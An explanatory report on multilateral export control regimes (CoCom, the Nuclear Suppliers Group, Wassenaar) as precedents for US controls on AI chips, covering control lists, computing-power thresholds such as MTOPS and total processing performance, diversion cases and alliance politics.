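# Multilateral Export Controls from CoCom to Wassenaar as Precedents for AI Chip Controls

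## What export control regimes are and how these four came about

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments control both weapons and dual-use items, such as jet engines and computers, which have civilian and military uses. Few of these items come from only one country, so supplier governments have tried since 1949 to coordinate their controls through groups known as export control regimes. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) embargoed strategic goods to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has set common conditions for nuclear exports since the 1970s. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has looser rules than CoCom, replaced it in 1996. These regimes are the obvious precedents for the controls that the United States began imposing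 in October 2022 on advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and on the machines that make them.

### List, licence, check, penalty

Every control starts from a list. Its entries are technical and narrow, because vague ones would restrict much harmless trade. For computers and chips, an entry usually contains a performance threshold, the level of computing power above which a sale needs a licence. A list can also name buyers. The American Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive specified goods only under licence, whatever their stated purpose. Some systems add a catch-all for unlisted items. In 2004, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its governments should require authorisation for such items if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive.

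A firm that wants to sell a listed item applies for a licence. In the United States, applications for dual-use items go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Officials ask what the item can do, who will use it and for what, and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. They may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The check on the end user is the weak point because, after delivery, the importer may sell the goods on to another country (re-export), and they may reach a user or country that no licence covers (diversion).

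The system also penalizes violations. Cadence, an American company, makes software that engineers use to design chips. BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015 for supporting supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), prosecutors charged that Cadence sold design tools to the university between 2015 and 2021 despite the listing. The company pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million. The case shows all four parts of the system and how slowly it works, with the penalty coming four years after the last sale.

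### Why one supplier cannot do it alone

If two countries make the same machine tool and only one refuses to sell it to a rival country, the rival will buy it from the other. The rival loses perhaps a few months, while the refusing country's firm loses the sale and its competitor gains money to spend on the next model. The firm that lost the sale will then press its own government to give way. Krige and Daniels (2023) state in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* that controls work only if all producers of a technology comply with them.

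American officials met this problem in March 1974, when they were looking for ways to restrain nuclear exports. A committee of exporters already had a list of items that should be exported only under safeguards, the accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion of nuclear material. France was not a member, and an internal report warned that the other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) adds that Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join a new group unless France did.

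The argument has limits. Only governments whose firms make a product need to agree to restrict it, so a government whose firms are the only makers can act alone. Substitutes are also rarely perfect, and if another supplier's machine is worse or takes two years to arrive, even one government's refusal to sell leaves the buyer worse off.

The United States can also get foreign firms to comply with its controls without their governments' agreement. Its foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover any firm in the world that used such inputs to produce chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It is unclear whether allies will tolerate this for long. In a 1984 memo quoted by Krige and Daniels, a British computer maker complained of American "technological imperialism".

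### The four cases

**CoCom.** American, British and French officials conceived CoCom in postwar discussions and brought in other West European governments, several of which doubted that an embargo was legal or wise. The Berlin crisis, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the proclamation of the People's Republic of China sped up the talks. The framework was complete in November 1949, and the committee began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, and CoCom had 17 members when it ended. Its targets were the Soviet Union and its European allies, as well as China.

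CoCom had no treaty, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study of East-West technology trade, expresses doubt that its members ever wrote their understanding down. They kept the committee's work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some of them to leave. They had no legal duty to obey its decisions, and it could not punish anyone, though American aid gave Washington some leverage in the early years. Yet a government that wanted to let a firm sell an embargoed item needed every member to consent to an exception, a one-time permission. Neutral countries stayed outside CoCom, and two of them, Sweden and Switzerland, could supply some of the same goods. They cooperated informally and not always predictably.

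**The Nuclear Suppliers Group.** In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that exports for peaceful use had helped to produce. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which is used to run such reactors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provided for safeguards on nuclear supplies, but it did little to discourage exporters from selling the most sensitive technology, which enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

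Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference. Seven governments founded the group: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. France, which had refused to sign the treaty and feared looking like part of a cartel of nuclear haves, joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. According to the National Security Archive, this limited the guidelines to what every member would accept. The group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. It has since grown to 48 governments, including China, which joined in 2004. No other export control regime has as many, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group's guidelines set conditions of supply without naming an enemy, and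 each government applies them through its own licences.

**The Wassenaar Arrangement.** With the Cold War over, CoCom's 17 members agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to close it, and did so on 31 March 1994, before a successor was ready. For more than two years, each country kept using the old CoCom lists on its own. In July 1996, 33 founding members reached final agreement on the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a suburb of The Hague. They included Russia, Poland and Hungary, all former targets of the embargo. The arrangement now has 42 members, and China is not one of them.

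Wassenaar's participants agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items, and then each decides for itself what to sell. No government can veto another's exports, which the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* contrasts with CoCom practice. The participants also have no agreed target, and the arrangement describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states". That allowed Russia to join, but it also makes Wassenaar awkward to use against any particular country.

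The American chip controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put into effect from 7 October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment. They widened American control over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or produce certain chips in China. Washington had been tightening controls on individual Chinese firms since 2018, and no single shock comparable to India's test prompted the new rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2022), the text of the rule, gives as reasons China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, human rights abuses and "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial technology to military use.

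The present controls are not, strictly speaking, a regime, because they have no membership or common decision rule. The United States decides for everything within reach of its own law, and it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a scholarly comparison of CoCom with the present controls, describes a mixture of unilateral, bilateral and small-group measures, which Washington preferred to trying to turn Wassenaar into a treaty aimed at China and Russia.

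The United States has also both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips covering most of the world; four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim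 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| | Start | Trigger | Members | Target | Who decides on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | January 1950; ended March 1994 | Berlin crisis, Soviet atomic bomb, communist victory in China | 7 at first, 17 at the end | Soviet bloc and China | All members together, for any exception |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | First meeting in 1975 | India's nuclear test of May 1974 | 7 at first, 48 now | No named state | Each government, under guidelines agreed by consensus |
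| Wassenaar Arrangement | July 1996 | End of the Cold War and of CoCom | 33 at first, 42 now | No named state | Each government, from lists agreed by consensus |
| Chip controls | October 2022 | Chinese military use of commercial technology | None; the United States, with matching Dutch and Japanese equipment rules | Chiefly China | The United States under its own law; other governments under theirs |

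### Who makes an AI chip

Several companies, usually in several countries, help produce an AI chip, and a government can apply a control at any stage.

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the circuits, using software from firms like Cadence. They send the design to a contract manufacturer, also called a foundry. TSMC in Taiwan is the best known, and SMIC is China's leading one. Foundries depend on equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. Their machines deposit thin layers of material on silicon, etch them, and print circuit patterns with ultraviolet light. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. The large South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are important suppliers, and the Chinese firm CXMT is trying to catch up. Most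 finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use the computing power themselves or rent it out over the internet.

American controls have spread along this chain. They began in 2022 with chips and equipment, and BIS added high-bandwidth memory in 2024. In 2025 BIS briefly required a licence to export design software to China, but dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The newest point of control is the data centre, which has no close counterpart in the trade that CoCom policed. A company in Beijing can rent time on chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms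 embargo.

China is also a producer at nearly every stage. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures chips, and AMEC makes chipmaking equipment. The target of these controls is therefore a potential alternative supplier as well as a customer, and an agreement among the present suppliers cannot change that.

### Three different aims

People who ask whether export controls "work" often have different purposes in mind, and a control that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

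One purpose of export controls is to deny buyers a specific weapon. The NSG, for example, allows a buyer to have reactors and fuel under inspection, but not a bomb. Such a regime succeeds only if the bomb isn't built, so a single diverted shipment can matter a great deal. But even bitter rivals may share the goal, as when the Soviet Union helped found the NSG while under CoCom embargo.

CoCom's controls on dual-use goods came to serve another purpose, keeping a lead over a rival. Krige and Daniels trace this purpose in American policy back to the 1970s, when the main goal became a technological gap of at least one generation. A natural measure of the lead is the number of years between one country's first delivery of a product and another's delivery of an equivalent. Some leakage is tolerable as long as the rival stays behind. But the work never ends because both sides keep advancing, and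 the rival cannot be a member of the regime. Three weeks before the chip controls began, Sullivan (2022), the US national security adviser at the time, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the old approach had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

The most demanding aim would be to slow a technology everywhere, including in the suppliers' own countries. None of the four cases has attempted this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and maintains that its guidelines have helped nuclear trade to grow. Wassenaar's members promised in their founding document not to impede "bona fide civil transactions", as quoted by the WTO. Even when the US government tightened the chip controls in November 2026, it said it was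 committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, with limits on the total computing power that companies could send to most countries, but it exempted the United States and 18 partners. It would have affected where the chips went far more than how many existed worldwide.

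The official reasons for the chip controls combine the first two aims. They include concerns about weapons of mass destruction, but AI chips are not tied to a particular weapon the way centrifuges are to nuclear bombs, and most of what the controls do makes more sense as an attempt to keep a lead. It is hard to judge whether selling China good chips, but not quite the best ones, serves that aim. Defenders argue that the sales keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers, while critics argue that they fill a gap Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill. Both could be right, in which case the answer depends on whether reliance slows China's chip industry more than the imported chips speed up its AI.

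## Deciding what to control and where to set the threshold

Anyone who writes a control list has to decide whether to restrict finished goods or the means of making them, and how many of either to list. For computers and chips, whose performance keeps improving, they also have to decide whether the threshold should stay fixed or rise with the technology. A fixed threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep a weapons laboratory from running a certain nuclear simulation, since the computing power the simulation needs doesn't change as commercial machines get faster. If the aim is to stay five years ahead of a rival, the threshold has to rise, or it will eventually cover ordinary office equipment.

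### CoCom's lists

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. Most of their work concerned the industrial list of dual-use items, which had three grades, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*:

- International List I held goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries without an exception.
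- International List II held goods that they could sell up to a stated quantity, in units or in value.
- International List III held goods that they could sell, provided that the exporting country watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom.

The quantity limits of List II are the most relevant to AI chips. A per-chip threshold treats an order for a hundred chips the same as an order for a hundred thousand, though the first has little military importance and the second may have a great deal. The AI Diffusion Rule in effect revived List II's quantity limits by capping total computing power for each country.

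CoCom did not publish its lists, but outsiders could largely infer them, because some members published national lists that were almost identical and the American list marked which items the United States controlled alone. Every few years the members reviewed the whole list. Four months before a review began, governments submitted proposals to add or delete items. Others answered with counterproposals, and two rounds of negotiation followed.

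In Washington, technical groups prepared the American position item by item. They asked who made the item inside and outside CoCom, what soldiers and civilians used it for, and whether a buyer could substitute something else. They also asked how fast the technology was changing and whether an engineer could learn to make the item by taking it apart. A designer of chip controls could use the same questions today. The American groups tended to dissolve between reviews, so the government was sometimes late with its own proposals.

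Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews:

| Date | Items on the embargo list | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | – |
| November 1951 | 270 | +184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | +15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
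| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1972 | 151 | −10 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 |

CoCom's list more than tripled in just over two years, a period that fell mostly within the Korean War. After the fighting stopped, members cut it by 36% in 1954 and by 35% in 1958. It then grew somewhat and settled at around 150 entries.

These entry counts are a rough guide to how much trade CoCom restricted. One entry may cover a single type of lathe, while another may cover all computers above a certain speed. The computer entry can restrict more and more trade even if nobody changes it, because ordinary machines get faster and exceed that speed. By 1978 the US government was reporting that reviews added and deleted only a few items, and that most changes modernised the technical descriptions. By then, the important decisions were about the figures within entries rather than the number of entries.

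### The Bucy report: products or know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the United States was restricting the wrong things. "Technology is not science and it is not products", the panel wrote in its report, as quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The panel used "technology" to mean the specific know-how that a firm needs to define a useful product, design it and manufacture it. A single imported computer will be out of date in a few years, but a country that learns to make computers can produce thousands and improve on them.

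This approach lengthened the list, even though officials could stop worrying about most finished goods. The Defense Department followed the report with a Military Critical Technologies List organised around fifteen broad areas, including software, computer networking, sensors and underwater systems. The new approach blurred the line between military and civilian uses, because a finished product often has an identifiable military or civilian buyer, but the know-how for making a good chip serves both.

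The report still supported controls on products. It recommended controlling computers even in commercial use, on the ground that their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. That is a poor test for a control list, because almost any modern machine would meet it.

The chip controls cover both chips and the means of producing them, including chipmaking machines, design software and help from American engineers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in December 2024 that new rules on foreign-made goods were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

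The machines used to make AI chips are probably easier to control than the chips themselves. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) explains that controls on supercomputers worked until the middle or late 1980s because the machines were large, manufacturers built few of them, and buyers needed the vendor's support for years. Mass-produced microprocessors had none of these features. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues written soon after the Cold War, pointed out that firms made microprocessors in runs of 100,000 or more, that tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase, and that users replaced a broken one instead of having it repaired. By these criteria, a modern lithography machine resembles an early supercomputer, and an AI chip resembles a microprocessor.

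A government that restricts only chipmaking machines leaves its rival free to import chips, and if it restricts only chips, the rival can build factories to make its own. This is a good argument for restricting both, but it is also one way that control lists get longer.

### Do control lists always grow?

Jake Sullivan often described the chip controls as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict rules for a few critical technologies. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that such yards grow. They attribute this to three pressures that they find both in the Cold War and today.

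A country's army draws on its whole economy, so officials who start by restricting weapons notice that weapons depend on civilian industry and end up wanting to restrict that too. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes this reasoning easier, and some members of Congress have followed it as far as calling for an end to all trade with China.

Governments also use export controls to punish or influence foreign behaviour. Carter administration officials wanted to influence Soviet behaviour by restricting exports of oil and gas equipment and common computers, which CoCom allowed. More recently, the United States has put Chinese firms on the Entity List over surveillance of the Uyghurs, arms for Russia and a spy balloon.

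The third pressure is domestic politics. An official who approves a sale that later looks bad will face Congress, while refusing a harmless sale only annoys a company. In the 1980s, the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

The CoCom counts do not fit a simple version of this argument. The list lost more than a third of its entries twice in four years, and in 1976 it was about half as long as at its 1952 peak. Tension with Moscow had eased after the Korean War, and European governments wanted to sell. CoCom's unanimity rule cannot explain the cuts by itself, since it let any member block a deletion as well as an addition. Voluntary membership probably mattered more, because it meant Washington had to keep the list acceptable to the other members.

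Lind and Mastanduno have a partial answer. Most of the growth they describe came after the counts end in 1976, and much of it was in American national controls, which were always stricter than CoCom's. They also accept that members settled on a narrow embargo in the 1960s and that it worked reasonably well. So the Cold War record supports the weaker claim that lists grow when fear rises and shrink when fear subsides and allies have a say.

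The chip controls fit the strong claim much better, at least until January 2025. The October 2023 update, a year after the first rule, tightened the performance test for chips, required licences for 43 more countries, and added several dozen technologies and materials for making advanced chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added software tools, high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. A month later, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard".

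But their three pressures explain only part of this growth. Much of it came from closing gaps in earlier rules. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both high computing power and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the computing power of its A100 chip but a connection of only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It added the new countries because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China, and the Federal Register text sets a presumption of approval for most of those countries' own firms. BIS later added memory because Chinese companies were buying it in huge volumes to use with their own chips. Buyers and sellers will find the gaps in any narrow control, so officials would have had to extend this one even if no politician had taken an interest.

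A longer list can also be easier to use. Companies complained that few people could understand the 2022 rule and that some exporters would stop legal sales to be safe. One source of confusion was a clause that covered any other listed item with the same performance as a restricted chip. In 2023 BIS replaced the clause with new paragraphs in nine named entries, so a count of entries would rise even though the rule covered largely the same goods.

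Since 2025 BIS has also dropped the licence requirement for design software and the control list entry for model weights. It gave up the software requirement in a bargain with China. The model weights entry was part of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned after a change of president and protests from industry and allies. Neither change came from a regular review like CoCom's.

### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

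Washington has tried before to define dangerous computing power with a single number. Until 1988 it relied on informal guidelines and talks with the few manufacturers. The manufacturers asked for a definition because they wanted to limit the Defense Department's ability to delay sales. In 1988 Congress defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform 160 million floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second. Two years later the Commerce Department replaced this with three limits, of 100, 150 and 300 million, for different groups of countries.

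The government then adopted a new unit, MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It measures what a machine could do on paper and not how fast it completes any real task. Under an agreement with Japan, the Bush administration applied special safeguards to exports of computers above 195 MTOPS. By 1993, engineers' desktop workstations had passed that level. The Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS that autumn, a tenfold increase in one step. Arms control officials got an export limit lowered from 2,000 to 1,500 in February 1994, but that lasted only until October 1995, when a new system sorted the world into four tiers:

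| Tier | Countries | Limit above which a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NATO allies, Australia, Japan | None |
| 2 | South and Central America, Pacific Rim, Eastern Europe | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, Pakistan, Israel and others | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq and a few others | No high-performance computers at all |

The two sides disagreed about what should determine a threshold. CoCom had considered what buyers could get elsewhere, and in May 1991 its members concluded that computers available outside the group reached only 26 MTOPS, far below what American firms wanted to sell. A joint study that year by the American and Russian academies of science used sales volume instead, and recommended looser controls on any system that had sold at least 100,000 units. Richard Lehman, an industry lobbyist, told Congress in 1993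 that even proof of foreign competition came too late, because by then the American firm had lost its market. He wanted the government to raise limits in advance. A representative of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, told Congress in 1994 that its products had an average life of 18 months.

Supporters of controls replied that delay was worth having even if it didn't last. Johnston describes a case from which they and the industry drew opposite lessons. In 1990 the supercomputer company Cray applied for a licence to sell a machine to India. The review dragged on until 1993, when India built its own supercomputer and began to sell it in competition with Cray. Industry called this a horror story. Supporters of controls argued that the years of waiting had held back India's covert work on nuclear weapons. They added that Cray had not lost the sale to a foreign rival, because India would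 not have had to build its own machine if anyone else had been offering an equivalent. Both accounts may be right, and the choice between them depends on how much a few years of delay are worth.

Moving the threshold also could not stop users from linking several permitted machines into one that exceeded it. Goodman and colleagues reported that a cluster of ordinary IBM workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They also described the transputer, a British microprocessor designed to be linked with others. Its makers had produced more than a million, and a competent workshop could assemble several hundred into a fast computer. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, names such linking as one of two reasons the MTOPS controls ran into trouble. The other was that officials had to revise the threshold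 constantly.

The best-known failure involved a poor end-use check and showed the risk that buyers could link computers together to exceed a limit. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister boasted that the ministry had acquired American computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, had no licence. Press reports put the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the limit for military users in Russia but below the limit for civilian ones. The 1995 rules left exporters to judge whether a user was military or civilian. The company said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, but the laboratory's own website mentioned nuclear explosives. Congress's auditors calculated that the laboratory could link the machines into a cluster of 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000, which would have exceeded the civilian limit too. Congress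 tightened the controls in November 1997.

On the other hand, adding up MTOPS overstates what a cluster can do. Processors working on one problem have to exchange results, and if the software manages this badly, they spend their time waiting. Goodman and colleagues estimated that Intel had put hundreds of person-years into such software for its parallel computers, and judged the hardware "all but useless" without it. They thought the software was still reasonably easy to control. This is no longer true for AI, because anyone can download good software for spreading work over many chips.

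### Total processing performance and performance density

The current American rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. If a chip is rated at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. Many AI chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out this difference, so a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting a different format.

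The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a data-centre company, gives the calculation for Nvidia's H200: 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, times 16, makes 15,832. The H100 has the same computing speed but less memory. For five well-known chips the results are:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
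| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| Nvidia H100 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 4.3 times |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half |

TPP alone would repeat the weakness of MTOPS. A manufacturer could cut the H100's design into four smaller chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, all below the line, and sell them in sets. In 2023 BIS therefore added a second measure:

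Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern transistor designs counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's density by adding older circuitry. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of roughly 19. A chip with a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area has the same density. For data-centre chips, the rule requires a licence at a density of 5.92 or more if the TPP is at least 1,600, so the four small chips would need one. Ten chips, each with a tenth of the H100's performance, would not, because each would have a TPP just under 1,600.

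A lower band also covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with these limits in mind. Its TPP is 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit. Its density, on a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, is about 2.9, or about 9% below the 3.2 limit.

On paper, seven H20s match one H100, since 7 × 2,368 is 16,576. The density rule did not prevent this substitution, but made it expensive. Nvidia could not sell small, efficient chips in sets, so each H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but delivers about a seventh of the computing power, and replacing one H100 takes about seven times as much silicon.

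The comparison is wrong in both directions. Seven H20s draw up to 2,800 watts, against 700 for one H100. They also have to pass data to one another, which is far slower than moving it within a chip. In a large training run, the buyer would have to connect and maintain seven times as many parts.

The H20 has more memory than the H100, at 96 gigabytes against 80, and reads it faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. When an AI model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating. A single H20 can therefore match or beat an H100 at this work, despite its much lower TPP. As a result, a measure chosen to limit the training of AI models let through a chip that was very good at running them. The Trump administration began requiring export licences for the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer.

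### The limits in force at the end of 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to take account of memory bandwidth. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) raised the level at which officials presume they will refuse a licence for China, but did not change which chips need one. Officials now decide case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets a set of conditions.

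The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit of 21,000. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia designed a chip to fit existing limits. The new limit is more than four times the main threshold, a jump like the one in 1993. But it isn't based on any published estimate of what China can make or buy elsewhere, the kind of question CoCom's members tried to answer in 1991.

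The November 2026 rule addresses the old problem of linked machines by counting their total computing power. A data centre's chips need a licence if it provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or H200s, to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The limit also applies to linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

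Before this, American controls did not cover rented computing power. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing it over the internet was outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

| What officials measure | Limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence for China and many other countries |
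| One data-centre chip | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | The same |
| One data-centre chip, lower band | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Licence, with lighter treatment of some sales |
| One chip that needs a licence for China | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions; otherwise a presumption of refusal |
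| A data centre or a linked group | More than 12 million TPP provided to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Licence for the chips, wherever the data centre is |

Counting the total is an improvement on MTOPS, which measured one machine at a time. But data-centre owners now have a reason to keep their sites technically separate, so that BIS does not add them together. And since the limit applies to what one data centre or linked group provides, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected owners without any of them exceeding it.

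## How CoCom kept its members together

CoCom's members mostly applied its lists for 44 years, although nothing obliged them to. American money largely explains why they did so in the first few years. After that the United States had less to offer, and it held the group together largely by asking for less than it wanted. When it insisted on more, in 1957, 1962 and 1982, several members refused.

### Aid and the Battle Act

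In 1949 American aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only about $1.8 billion. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, follows both figures up to 1955, when trade overtook aid:

| Year | US economic and military aid ($ billion) | Exports to and imports from Eastern Europe ($ billion) | Aid divided by trade |
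|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 1950 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

If anything, the table understates American leverage. A dollar of aid is worth more to a country than a dollar of trade, which it has to pay for in goods, and the embargo covered only part of the trade. But the aid went from entirely economic in 1949 to about three-quarters military by 1955, and Washington could hardly withdraw military aid without weakening defences it wanted for its own security.

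Congress turned the leverage into an explicit threat with the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for ending aid to any country that sold restricted goods to communist states. No country ever lost aid under the act, though this doesn't show that every ally obeyed, because the President could continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security. CoCom's approval of a sale as an exception gave him grounds to do so. American officials therefore had a reason to approve allied sales they disliked, since the alternative was a fight over aid.

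The act may have had some effect through publicity. Each year the State Department sent Congress a report listing the countries, products and values in these cases, and some governments probably preferred not to appear in it.

### Drawing in Sweden and Switzerland

European members did not want to embargo goods that communist countries could buy from Sweden or Switzerland, whose industries had come through the Second World War intact. The United States got these two neutral countries to follow most of the embargo by withholding American materials they needed.

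In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union, according to *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), a history that draws on CoCom's archives. Washington wanted limits on Swedish-made goods as well, and delayed supplies until it got them. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a Swedish official and later head of the United Nations, gave the American ambassador unofficial assurances. The Swedish government told firms to refuse orders for goods on the CoCom lists unless it approved the deal. Firms were to tell customers that they lacked capacity or raw materials.

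The Swiss offered to hold strategic exports at their 1949–50 level. Britain and France thought this was enough, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases. In talks that July, the American negotiator, Harold Linder, said he wanted "no quota" at all, and the Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible", according to a State Department telegram. They settled on an oral bargain, the Hotz-Linder agreement, which cut exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level. By avoiding a treaty, Switzerland kept its neutrality intact on paper, as the historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo (2024). Switzerland ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists, but continued to restrict some trade.

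The neutrals' rules were looser than CoCom's, which helps explain why they supplied about half of all non-communist exports to communist Europe during the Korean War. But on some goods Sweden was stricter than CoCom's members, and Polish buyers who could not get ball bearings there bought them from NATO countries. Jensen-Eriksen suggests this was because each neutral faced Washington alone and had to keep proving that it could be trusted, while a small member such as Denmark could find allies inside the committee. Washington's influence over the neutrals still had limits. Finland stopped re-exports of Western goods but would not stop selling Finnish tankers and copper to the Soviet Union.

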